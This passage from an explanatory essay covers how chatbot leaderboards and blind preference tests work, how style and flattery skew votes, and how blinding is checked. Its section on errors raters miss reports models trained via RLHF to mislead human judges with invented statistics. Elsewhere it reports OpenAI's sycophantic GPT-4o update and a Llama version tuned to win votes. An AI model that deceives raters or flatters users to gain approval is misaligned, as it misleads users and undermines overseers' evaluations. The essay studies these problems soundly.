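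| Invented example | Share of actual votes | Share the fitted ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64% | 58% |
| B against C | 64% | 58% |
| A against C | 60% | 66% |

A model's single rating is an average over the opponents, prompts and voters that happened to be in its comparisons. It can't show that C does unusually well against A, perhaps because C is better at the kind of prompt A handles badly.

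The ratings are also relative. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a high rating doesn't show that a model's answers are good. Scale AI, which uses the same method, counts a tie as half a win for each side, so the ranking doesn't record whether the user thought both answers were excellent or both were useless.

Small differences at the top of a leaderboard mean little to an individual user. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Scale AI's ranking with 1,113 points and Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 1,094. That lead corresponds to GPT-5 Chat winning about 53 of every 100 votes between the two, after adjustments for length, formatting and loading time.

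Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, 1,000 independent votes would leave a margin of error of about 22 rating points. But the votes aren't all independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the Arena data it used did not identify voters, so one person could have cast many of the votes.

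The policy also lets companies choose the system prompt for their own models, so the rating applies to a model together with its instructions. Companies can test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and then release whichever they like. A version that ranks first partly by luck tends to score lower later, which is regression to the mean again. In a reply to critics, Arena estimates that choosing the top scorer raises its score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release.

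Arena's most important recent change came on 12 May 2026, when it began counting votes from chats in which users talk to a model they chose by name. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen, unnamed models. These comparisons have the advantage of including longer and harder prompts from people who were already doing something else.

However, voters in these sessions favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates the size of this bias and adjusts the ratings for it. The familiar style may have fitted the conversation better, but these users also knew whose model they had been talking to, and some may have recognised another model from the same company and voted for it. Blinding is probably weaker in these votes than in ones where both models start a new conversation.

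### GPT-4o against GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, the previous default. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the many complaints on Reddit. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that it returned for paying users.

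A blind comparison of answers can address only some of these complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found expressions of attachment in 402 (27%). Other posts described disrupted work or objected to losing the choice of model. A user who had built a business process around GPT-4o could reasonably object to losing it overnight even if GPT-5's answers were better.

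*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a lost companion, not a rational assessment of lost capability. The complaints about work don't fit that description well. Many users also said GPT-5's answers were colder and more robotic, and two blind comparisons soon tested that claim.

An anonymous developer built the first, a website that showed pairs of answers to the same prompts and let visitors vote over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat reported that the site had received more than 213,000 views within about two weeks of GPT-5's release. Among users who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5.

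Those posts are poor evidence about users in general because people chose whether to take the test and whether to publish the result. A GPT-4o fan who unexpectedly picks GPT-5 has a more interesting result to share. The short, five-round version is also unreliable for individuals. Someone with no preference would favour one model by at least four votes to one more than a third of the time by chance. In 20 rounds, they would produce a split of 15 to 5 or wider only about 4% of the time.

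The test also removed much of what people were complaining about. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise visitors could have told them apart too easily. But GPT-4o's fans liked its warm, expansive style. The site could show which model people preferred under those instructions, but not whether they preferred GPT-4o as they had known it. Visitors also judged answers to the site's prompts rather than to prompts they had written themselves.

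Surge AI ran a more careful study, which it describes as double-blind. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations, writing their own prompts to seek personal advice, vent or chat casually. They saw answers from GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 labelled A and B, with the labels assigned at random for each conversation. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and had no preference in 9%.

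These percentages correspond to about 408 votes for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o won 52.7% of the 774 decisive votes. If evaluators had no overall preference, that share would have a standard error of √(0.25/774), or 1.8 percentage points, which puts the result about 1.5 standard errors from even. In that case, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Some evaluators voted more than once, and if each person's votes tended to agree, the true uncertainty is larger.

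Surge AI's initial description, that evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, is closer to the evidence than its conclusion that they showed "a clear preference for GPT-4o". Even a slight preference might not appear if the study were repeated. The lead equals 19 rating points, the same as the gap between the top two models on Scale AI's leaderboard. A study would need roughly 2,700 independent decisive votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

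The detailed ratings support some of the complaints more than the overall vote does. Evaluators said both models sounded robotic in more than half of the conversations, though GPT-4o did clearly better. They also noted sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations and 2% of GPT-5's. Some people wanted to feel understood and others wanted practical advice, so the same answer could please one evaluator and annoy another.

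Surge AI sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies. It funded the study itself and had no obvious reason to favour either model, but its conclusion that companies need to work more on personality suits its business. Surge AI also doesn't say who besides the evaluators was blinded. That matters less for the vote count than for the examples its staff selected to illustrate the two personalities.

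An average close to even can hide strong individual preferences. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 20 pairs of texts by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. One preferred GPT-5 on all six qualities they rated, while another preferred GPT-4o on four. Surge AI's vote could have come from evaluators who were almost all indifferent, or from two groups who strongly disagreed. The evaluators averaged fewer than two conversations each, so the study's data can hardly distinguish between these possibilities.

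"GPT-5" also referred to more than one model. Both tests used the chat version, which doesn't reason at length before answering. In a later update, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* leaderboard, which did not include GPT-4o, placed GPT-5 Chat joint first among 22 models and the reasoning version 14th, 19th or 21st, depending on how much effort it was set to use. Users whom ChatGPT had switched to the reasoning version may therefore have had a different experience from people in either blind test. Neither test examined how well ChatGPT chose between versions.

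In both tests, the models had no shared history with the people judging them. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, many users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. To test that, researchers would need to recruit committed GPT-4o users, give both models the same saved history and instructions, and let each person use them for several weeks under neutral names. If these users still preferred GPT-4o, its name could not be the main explanation. Even if they didn't, they might have good reasons to want a say in when a company replaces a model.

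### Revealing whether a person or an AI wrote the answer

Researchers can measure how much a name matters by hiding it from some people and showing it to others. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, which they call a field experiment. They took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, collected a human answer to each, and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama the same questions. Their 846 participants came from a paid research platform. Each participant saw up to five questions, each with one human and one AI answer, and about half were told which was which.

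Participants preferred the AI answers in both groups. Disclosure shifted choices slightly towards the human answers, by 0.109 on the log-odds scale, or at most 2.7 percentage points. Parshakov and colleagues describe this drop in preference for AI as significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than their analysis suggests.

They calculated their standard error of 0.051 by treating people of the same gender as a cluster. That method needs many clusters to be reliable, and gender provides only two or three. With 3,206 choices split evenly between the groups, the standard error should be at least 0.07, even if every choice were independent. The shift is then at most about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Their reported differences between men and women, and between programmers and others, have the same problem.

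Other experiments make it more plausible that disclosing the source affects ratings. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) describes one in which people rated AI content above human content when they didn't know the source, and the gap narrowed when they did. The brief attributes this mainly to a liking for human work, not a dislike of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labeled as made by AI. Labels may matter more for art than for factual answers, because people often value the effort and intention behind a work of art.

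Readers may have good reasons to change their preference once they learn a text's source. They may trust a named person more because that person has relevant experience or will be held responsible for mistakes. A blinded comparison shows which text people prefer when they don't know the source. When the source matters to readers, investigators should also run the comparison with it visible and report both results.

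The human answers in this experiment averaged 1,515 characters, while the four AI models' averages ranged from 1,854 to 2,265. Hiding the source did not remove this difference, so the blinded preference for AI could partly have been a preference for longer answers.

### What leaderboard votes measure

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment with six models and misleading descriptions, argues that the preference data behind leaderboards measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". However, participants in that experiment read a model's name, release year and ability scores before using it, and then rated only that model. Arena's voters compare two answers without being told where either came from, so a company's reputation can favour its answer only if voters recognise the source or think they do.

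Even a few voters recognising a model could affect the rankings. Suppose two models are equally good, but 10% of votes come from people who recognise one of them and always choose it. If the remaining votes split evenly, that model will win 55% of the vote and lead by 35 rating points, which is more than the gap between first and second place on Scale AI's leaderboard. Voters who recognise and favour the other model would offset some of this lead. Arena filters out votes where an answer reveals the model's identity, but this can't catch voters who recognise a model's writing style.

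Morabito and colleagues' results give a modest reason to trust the rankings. They had used public rankings to sort their models into levels, and participants produced better work with the higher-ranked ones. But almost any test would put GPT-5 above GPT-3.5, so this doesn't show that Arena can correctly order two models that are 20 points apart.

Their argument applies much better to surveys that name the product. Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed 388 AI users for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Habit or loyalty might explain this, but the two groups may also have wanted different things from an assistant. A survey can still cover price, interface and reliability over months of use, which Arena's votes leave out.

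Expectations can also affect blind votes even when no one recognises a model, because people may come to expect more from AI in general and become harder to satisfy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this effect in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models with fixed versions, so changes to the models could not explain any change in the votes.

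For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

The increase also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time, so new and more critical visitors can't fully explain it, although they identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. A more serious concern is that people may have started asking harder questions. The increase remained after they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and also appeared among easy English prompts. But the data didn't include the text of the prompts, so they could have missed some change in difficulty. Rising standards seem the most likely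 explanation, though probably not the only one.

Users' rising standards have little effect on Arena's ranking because they apply to both answers in a comparison. But a company that tracks the share of satisfied users could conclude that an unchanged assistant had got worse, and its users could sincerely make the same complaint. Rising standards don't explain why people preferred GPT-4o to its successor, because those people were comparing the two models at the same time.

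Anyone who needs absolute ratings over time can include a few unchanged models in every round and measure how much those models' ratings change. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by estimating each month's drift from pairs that did not include the model they were checking. Subtracting that drift reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. The correction works whether voters have become stricter or their questions have become harder, as long as the change affects all the models about equally.

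## Separating style from substance once names are hidden

Hiding the assistants' names stops voters from favouring a brand, but a model can still win a blind vote through length, formatting, confidence or flattery, even if its content is no better.

The presentation of answers on Arena has changed quickly. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, compared answers from the summer of 2024 with those from April to July 2025. The average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens (words or parts of words), the number of bold passages from 6 to 18, and the share of answers with a positive tone from 12% to 18%. Newer models' answers may be longer because they contain more information, but companies can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Arena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human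 preference" (Willison, 2025).

### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. Paid raters then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

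| Instruction about tone | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers sounded more confident, the raters marked fewer errors but the researchers found more. The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per row, so chance could explain the rise in real errors, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for chance to explain.

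The instruction changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests with that instruction, up from 3.5%, and the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. The experiment is good evidence that raters overlook errors in confident answers, but it did not hold the content constant.

Raters in a separate group gave higher quality scores to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), though an assertive tone may be justified when an answer is good. By contrast, Caoui's analysis suggests that Arena's voters slightly preferred a neutral tone to an assertive one, and that they disliked a tentative tone about four times as much as an assertive one. Much of the apparent preference for confidence may therefore come from a dislike of hedging.

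Missed errors matter more when developers train models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the programs, they replaced the rating predictor with a simple rule.

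Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers did not tell either group whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted ratings for the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
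| Questions, predicted Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After the first kind of training, the readers misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing. The readers used the full three minutes whether or not the model had been trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

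The models were small, the judges were hurried, and the rule for programs was crude. Wen and colleagues chose that rule because the students also relied on a few simple tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from what the training rewarded rather than from training itself.

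Much of what persuaded the readers was in the content of the trained model's answers, which included invented statistics, one-sided selections of evidence and more consistent arguments for the wrong conclusion. Adjusting a ranking for length and bold text would not correct for any of these.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a product already in wide use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

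OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it trusted the users' reaction and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had decided this was a mistake, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

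Expectation probably did little to raise the test users' ratings, because OpenAI thought the change would be subtle and did not announce it even at launch. If the users were responding to the answers themselves, hiding the version's name would not have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy praise today but find it tiresome, or be harmed by it, a month later. OpenAI did not give figures for its user tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly people preferred the flattering version.

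### How much flattery people reward

Later experiments assigned people to more or less flattering assistants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies of advice about personal conflicts, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than the non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Yet the sycophantic advice had worse effects, making participants more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

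However, more praise does not always earn a higher rating. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested answers that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose as the answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell once the answers became sycophantic. In most conditions, people also found the most flattering answers less warm than the mildly affirming ones.

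Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile the two results. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, and with no instructions. In a separate benchmark, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

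Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the one with no instructions. The version with no instructions already agreed with users much of the time, so more flattery may have had little room to raise the ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

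The "accuracy-approval gap" in the title combines two different tasks. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the participants discussed matters such as a four-day working week, which have no correct answer. The accuracy-first version may also have disagreed more often or argued more bluntly, and people could dislike either. In a second study, 198 people used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A model graded the final emails without information about which version each person had used, and found no significant difference in quality between the flattering versions and the others.

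### Adding style to the voting model

If a study has recorded the answers as well as the votes, investigators can estimate how much of a lead goes with style. The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ratings explains each vote only by which two models took part. Style control adds the measured differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = quality of A − quality of B + weights × style differences

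The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, so they are zero when A is equally likely to win or lose. Software estimates the quality scores and the weights together from all the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the quality scores, so it is based on who would win if the two answers had the same style.

In an invented example, people cast 1,000 votes, each comparing an answer from A with one from B. A's answer is about twice as long in 800 of the votes and the same length in the other 200.

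| Votes | A's wins | A's share | Log-odds | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer twice as long (800) | 496 | 62% | 0.49 | 85 |
| Answers the same length (200) | 108 | 54% | 0.16 | 28 |
| All votes (1,000) | 604 | 60.4% | 0.42 | 73 |

The difference in quality is 0.16, the value at equal length. Subtracting this from the 0.49 in the first row gives the weight for being twice as long, 0.33. Adjusting for length reduces A's lead from 73 points to 28.

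Adjusting for length also makes A's lead much less certain. The margin of error grows from about 22 points to about 48, because the adjusted lead uses only the 200 votes at equal length. These votes alone are not enough to tell whether A is still ahead. Arena reduces this uncertainty by estimating one set of weights from all its models' votes, which assumes that length has the same effect for every model and every question.

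LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment on Arena. For each answer, it counts tokens, headings, lists and bold passages, then divides the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. An answer of 40 tokens is therefore treated as much longer than one of 20, while 520 tokens is treated as nearly the same as 500. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249 for a difference of one standard deviation. If two models were equally good, a length difference of that size would give the longer answer about 56% of the votes. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

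Those models are now outdated, but the method is still in use. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*, which also estimated the weight for length from two much smaller sets of recent votes. The estimates were 0.169 and 0.394, and both confidence intervals include the 2024 value. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone.

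Investigators can also check an adjustment for style by deliberately changing a model's style. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using a test in which GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They ran the baseline model against itself, but told one copy to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

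| Instruction to the same model | Original win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The adjustment removed nearly all of the reward for detail and most of the penalty for brevity. The concise answers may have deserved some of the remaining penalty, since they could have omitted something useful.

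Adjusting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust for style, so the closer match doesn't show that the new ranking measured pure quality. More likely, GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length even more than Arena's voters did.

A company could exploit a simple adjustment for answer length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were about as long as the baseline's and much better. The calculation then attributed the failures to shortness. The adjusted win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% before adjustment. Penalizing large length weights reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

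### What an adjustment can remove

The formula doesn't separate padding from detail the reader needed. If better models write longer answers because they cover more of the question, the weight for length will include some of the value of that coverage, and the adjustment will subtract it. The same can happen with headings and lists, which can make an answer easier to use. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and planned to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena gives the same warning about positive tone, which may be more common in good answers.

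The adjustment also depends on which features are counted as style. *MedArena* (2026) applied the method to clinicians' preferences and treated the presence of citations as a style variable. Clinicians may have good reason to prefer an answer they can check, provided the sources exist. Adjusting for citations treats that preference as a matter of style, like a preference for bold text.

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government site where people vote on pairs of unnamed models. When the researchers adjusted only for formatting, Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

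They then added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. With all of these in the model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. Extra length was associated with 8% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 17%. Arena's four original features did not include vocabulary variety, and it is hard to say whether it is decoration or a sign of careful writing.

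This fuller adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but the additional features raised the share of individual votes predicted correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Style can have a small influence on each vote and still change the ranking, because a model that uses bold text tends to use it in almost every answer and many models have similar ratings.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the adjusted rankings measured ability better. They recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right. If a model leads in both, its measured style can't easily explain the lead. If it leads only before the adjustment, readers know that the result depends on whether they count its style as a virtue.

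Adjusting for length also requires the models' answers to overlap in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that every model must have produced some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check this. If A's answers in the invented example had always been twice as long as B's, there would be no 200 votes at equal length. The software would still report an adjusted lead, but the adjustment would be based on how length affected the results of other models. Investigators can fix this by telling each model to write some shorter and some longer answers.

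### Whose taste in style

Even a perfect estimate of the average weight would be wrong for many users. Caoui allowed tastes to vary between people and between prompts. On average, voters liked longer answers, bold text and emojis, but their estimated tastes varied widely. If tastes are normally distributed, as the analysis assumes, about 26% of users would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers, 44% would prefer less bold text, and 46% would prefer no emojis. Hardly anyone would prefer a model with lower scores on tests of knowledge.

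The data contain only about one and a half votes per user or session, so these percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The data support the differences between tasks more directly. Tables helped an answer when people wanted information or practical advice, but tended to hurt it in writing tasks. Using the same weight for tables in every task would therefore give them too little credit in informational and advice answers and too much in writing tasks.

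A style that people enjoy is part of what they are choosing in an assistant, so the original votes of people with similar tastes would be their best guide. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who plans to tell the assistant how to write. Neither ranking would help them spot a confident answer that is wrong.

### Varying content and style separately

An experiment can hold content constant rather than estimate the effect of doing so. Investigators write a correct answer and a flawed one, each in a plain and a polished style. Someone who does not know the study's purpose should then check that both versions of each answer make the same claims. This check is easy to neglect, but it matters because changing the tone can also change the content. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a more cautious tone also changed how much content the models produced.

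Raters compare the four versions in pairs. Suppose, in another invented example, that the correct answer beats the flawed one in 70% of votes when both have the same style, and that the polished version beats the plain one in 60% when both have the same content. The log-odds are 0.85 for content and 0.41 for style. If the two effects add on the log-odds scale, the plain correct answer should beat the polished flawed one with log-odds of 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, or in 61% of votes. Polishing the flawed answer would then raise its share of the vote against the plain correct answer from 30% to 39%.

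Investigators should also run that last comparison directly. If the correct answer wins only 45% of the votes, the effects aren't simply additive. Polish may, for example, be stopping people from noticing the flaw, which is worse than just pleasing them.

Planted errors test this more directly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found the judges too lenient towards factual errors. In a version of this design that also varies style, investigators insert a known error into half of the answers in each style and ask raters to mark any mistakes. They need the correct answers too, because raters sometimes mark errors that aren't there.

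Suppose raters mark an error in 50% of flawed answers written plainly but only 30% of flawed answers written in a polished style. If they also mark an error in 10% of correct answers in both styles, polish has made real errors harder to spot. But if they mark an error in 25% of the plain correct answers and 5% of the polished correct ones, the gap between flawed and correct answers is 25 points in both styles, so polish has mainly made raters less willing to report errors.

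Adjustment is the better choice when thousands of votes already exist, the models' styles overlap and the features are easy to count. It takes little work and covers the questions people actually asked. It suits a public leaderboard, which has too many answers to rewrite by hand.

The experiment is better for studying confidence, flattery or persuasive argument, which software measures badly. It is also better when a company needs to know whether a particular change in tone caused a rise in approval. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI could have written the same correct and incorrect advice in its old and new tones, then checked whether users approved of the incorrect advice more in the new tone. This would have required a few hundred carefully written answers but no new leaderboard.

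Each rater should see only a few planted errors, and only one version of any answer. Raters who catch several errors will start looking for more and read more suspiciously than an ordinary user would.

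## Checking that the blinding held

Participants may work out which treatment they received even when investigators hide it carefully. The usual check is to ask them to guess, but few trials do so. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of supposedly blinded trials had tested the blinding. Investigators who did test it concluded that it had held in at most half of those trials.

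### How to ask

The best check is to ask people which of the two treatments they think they had, because asking whether the treatment was "real" can be ambiguous. Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, analysed a trial of spinal manipulation in which researchers asked back pain patients whether they had received "a real chiropractic treatment for back pain". The patients had learned beforehand that clinics had used both the real procedure and the sham, so someone who suspected the sham could still reasonably say yes.

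Participants also need a "don't know" option. In a 1994 statin trial, 253 of 416 participants said they didn't know whether they had taken the drug or the placebo (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025, *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*). When the investigators pressed them to choose, 246 did, and 124 of those were right, about half, as expected from guessing. This suggests that they really didn't know, and weren't choosing the option only to seem balanced, a worry that *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* describes. Investigators can get both kinds of answer by offering "don't know" first and then asking for a best guess.

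A confidence rating distinguishes a hunch from near certainty. The back pain patients also rated their certainty from 0 to 100, and these ratings suggested weaker beliefs than their yes-or-no answers did.

Participants' reasons for guessing which treatment they received can matter more than the guesses themselves. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, contrast two patients who correctly guess that they are on an antidepressant. One guesses because of a dry mouth, a side effect, and may then start to feel better because they believe they are taking the drug. The other guesses because they already feel better, which may mean that the drug works. People's reasons don't always make sense. In a small trial described in *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, one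 person who had received the real treatment guessed the control because the sessions contained about as much massage and discussion as they had expected.

Soon after the treatment, before it has had time to work, investigators should ask participants whether they think it was real or sham. Asking early mainly tests how convincing the sham was, because later guesses also reflect how participants have fared since.

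### The Bang index

The Bang blinding index summarises the guesses in one arm of a trial:

Index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone who answered

"Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equally common.

In the knee surgery trial, Moseley and colleagues asked patients at every follow-up visit which procedure they had undergone. At two weeks, 13.8% of the sham group and 13.2% of the two surgery groups guessed placebo. If everyone else guessed surgery, the indices are:

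| Group | Guessed surgery | Guessed placebo | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.138 − 0.862 = −0.72 |
| Surgery | 86.8% | 13.2% | 0.868 − 0.132 = +0.74 |

The two indices sum to about 0.01. The sum measures how much the groups' beliefs about their treatment differed, and here they were nearly the same, although with so few patients the sum's margin of error is about 0.2. If 30% of each group had said "don't know" and the shares guessing placebo had stayed the same, the indices would have been −0.42 and +0.44, and the sum would still have been 0.01.

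One arm's index can suggest that blinding failed even when the sum of both arms' indexes is small. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include, all 42 people who had real needling guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 people in the sham group also thought they had had real needling, so the two indexes added up to only 0.19.

Another common measure, the James index, combines the arms and gives extra weight to "don't know". It can hide a serious failure because it is 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, but also if half of each group guesses correctly and the other half says "don't know". The Bang index is 0 for both groups in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Researchers often treat blinding as adequate if the Bang index is within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero, but these limits are rules of thumb, and publishing the response counts is more informative.

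*Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) describes two ways blinding can succeed. In "random guess", each group is evenly split on whether they got the real treatment. In "wishful thinking", most people in both groups think they got it, as in Moseley's trial. Bang adds that "wishful thinking" may be a misleading name, since people may just assume that anything resembling a treatment is one.

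Bang simulated trials of a useless treatment with 500 people per group. People who believed they had been treated reported outcomes 0.2 standard deviations better on average, and those who believed they were controls reported outcomes 0.2 worse. The treatment appeared to do nothing under both random guessing and wishful thinking. When both groups had a blinding index of 0.4, it appeared to help by 0.16 standard deviations, which is the sum of the indices (0.8) multiplied by the effect of belief (0.2). This calculation works as long as the two beliefs shift people's answers equally far in opposite directions.

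The two kinds of successful blinding can give different results. Moseley's trial compared surgery with a sham among people who mostly believed they had had real surgery. The three groups also had similar expectations: at two weeks, they recalled having expected a benefit of 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. A trial in which people guessed at random would have compared people with much more doubt. It would be sure to give the same answer as Moseley's only if the effects of belief and surgery were additive.

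### Pain, taste and other clues

Functional unblinding occurs when participants work out their group from the effects or features of what they received. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) examines it in two trials of a fertility procedure. In this procedure, a clinician passes a thin plastic tube through the cervix into the womb and scrapes off a little of the lining. In the sham, the tube stayed in the vagina because inserting it further might have caused an accidental scratch.

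The sham was much gentler than the real procedure. Women rated their pain at 4.5 out of 10 after the real procedure and 1.4 after the sham. The next day, 67% of the real-procedure group bled, compared with 16% of the sham group.

| Group (139 women each) | Guessed scratching | Guessed sham | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 89 | 18 | 32 | 0.51 |
| Sham | 40 | 72 | 27 | 0.23 |

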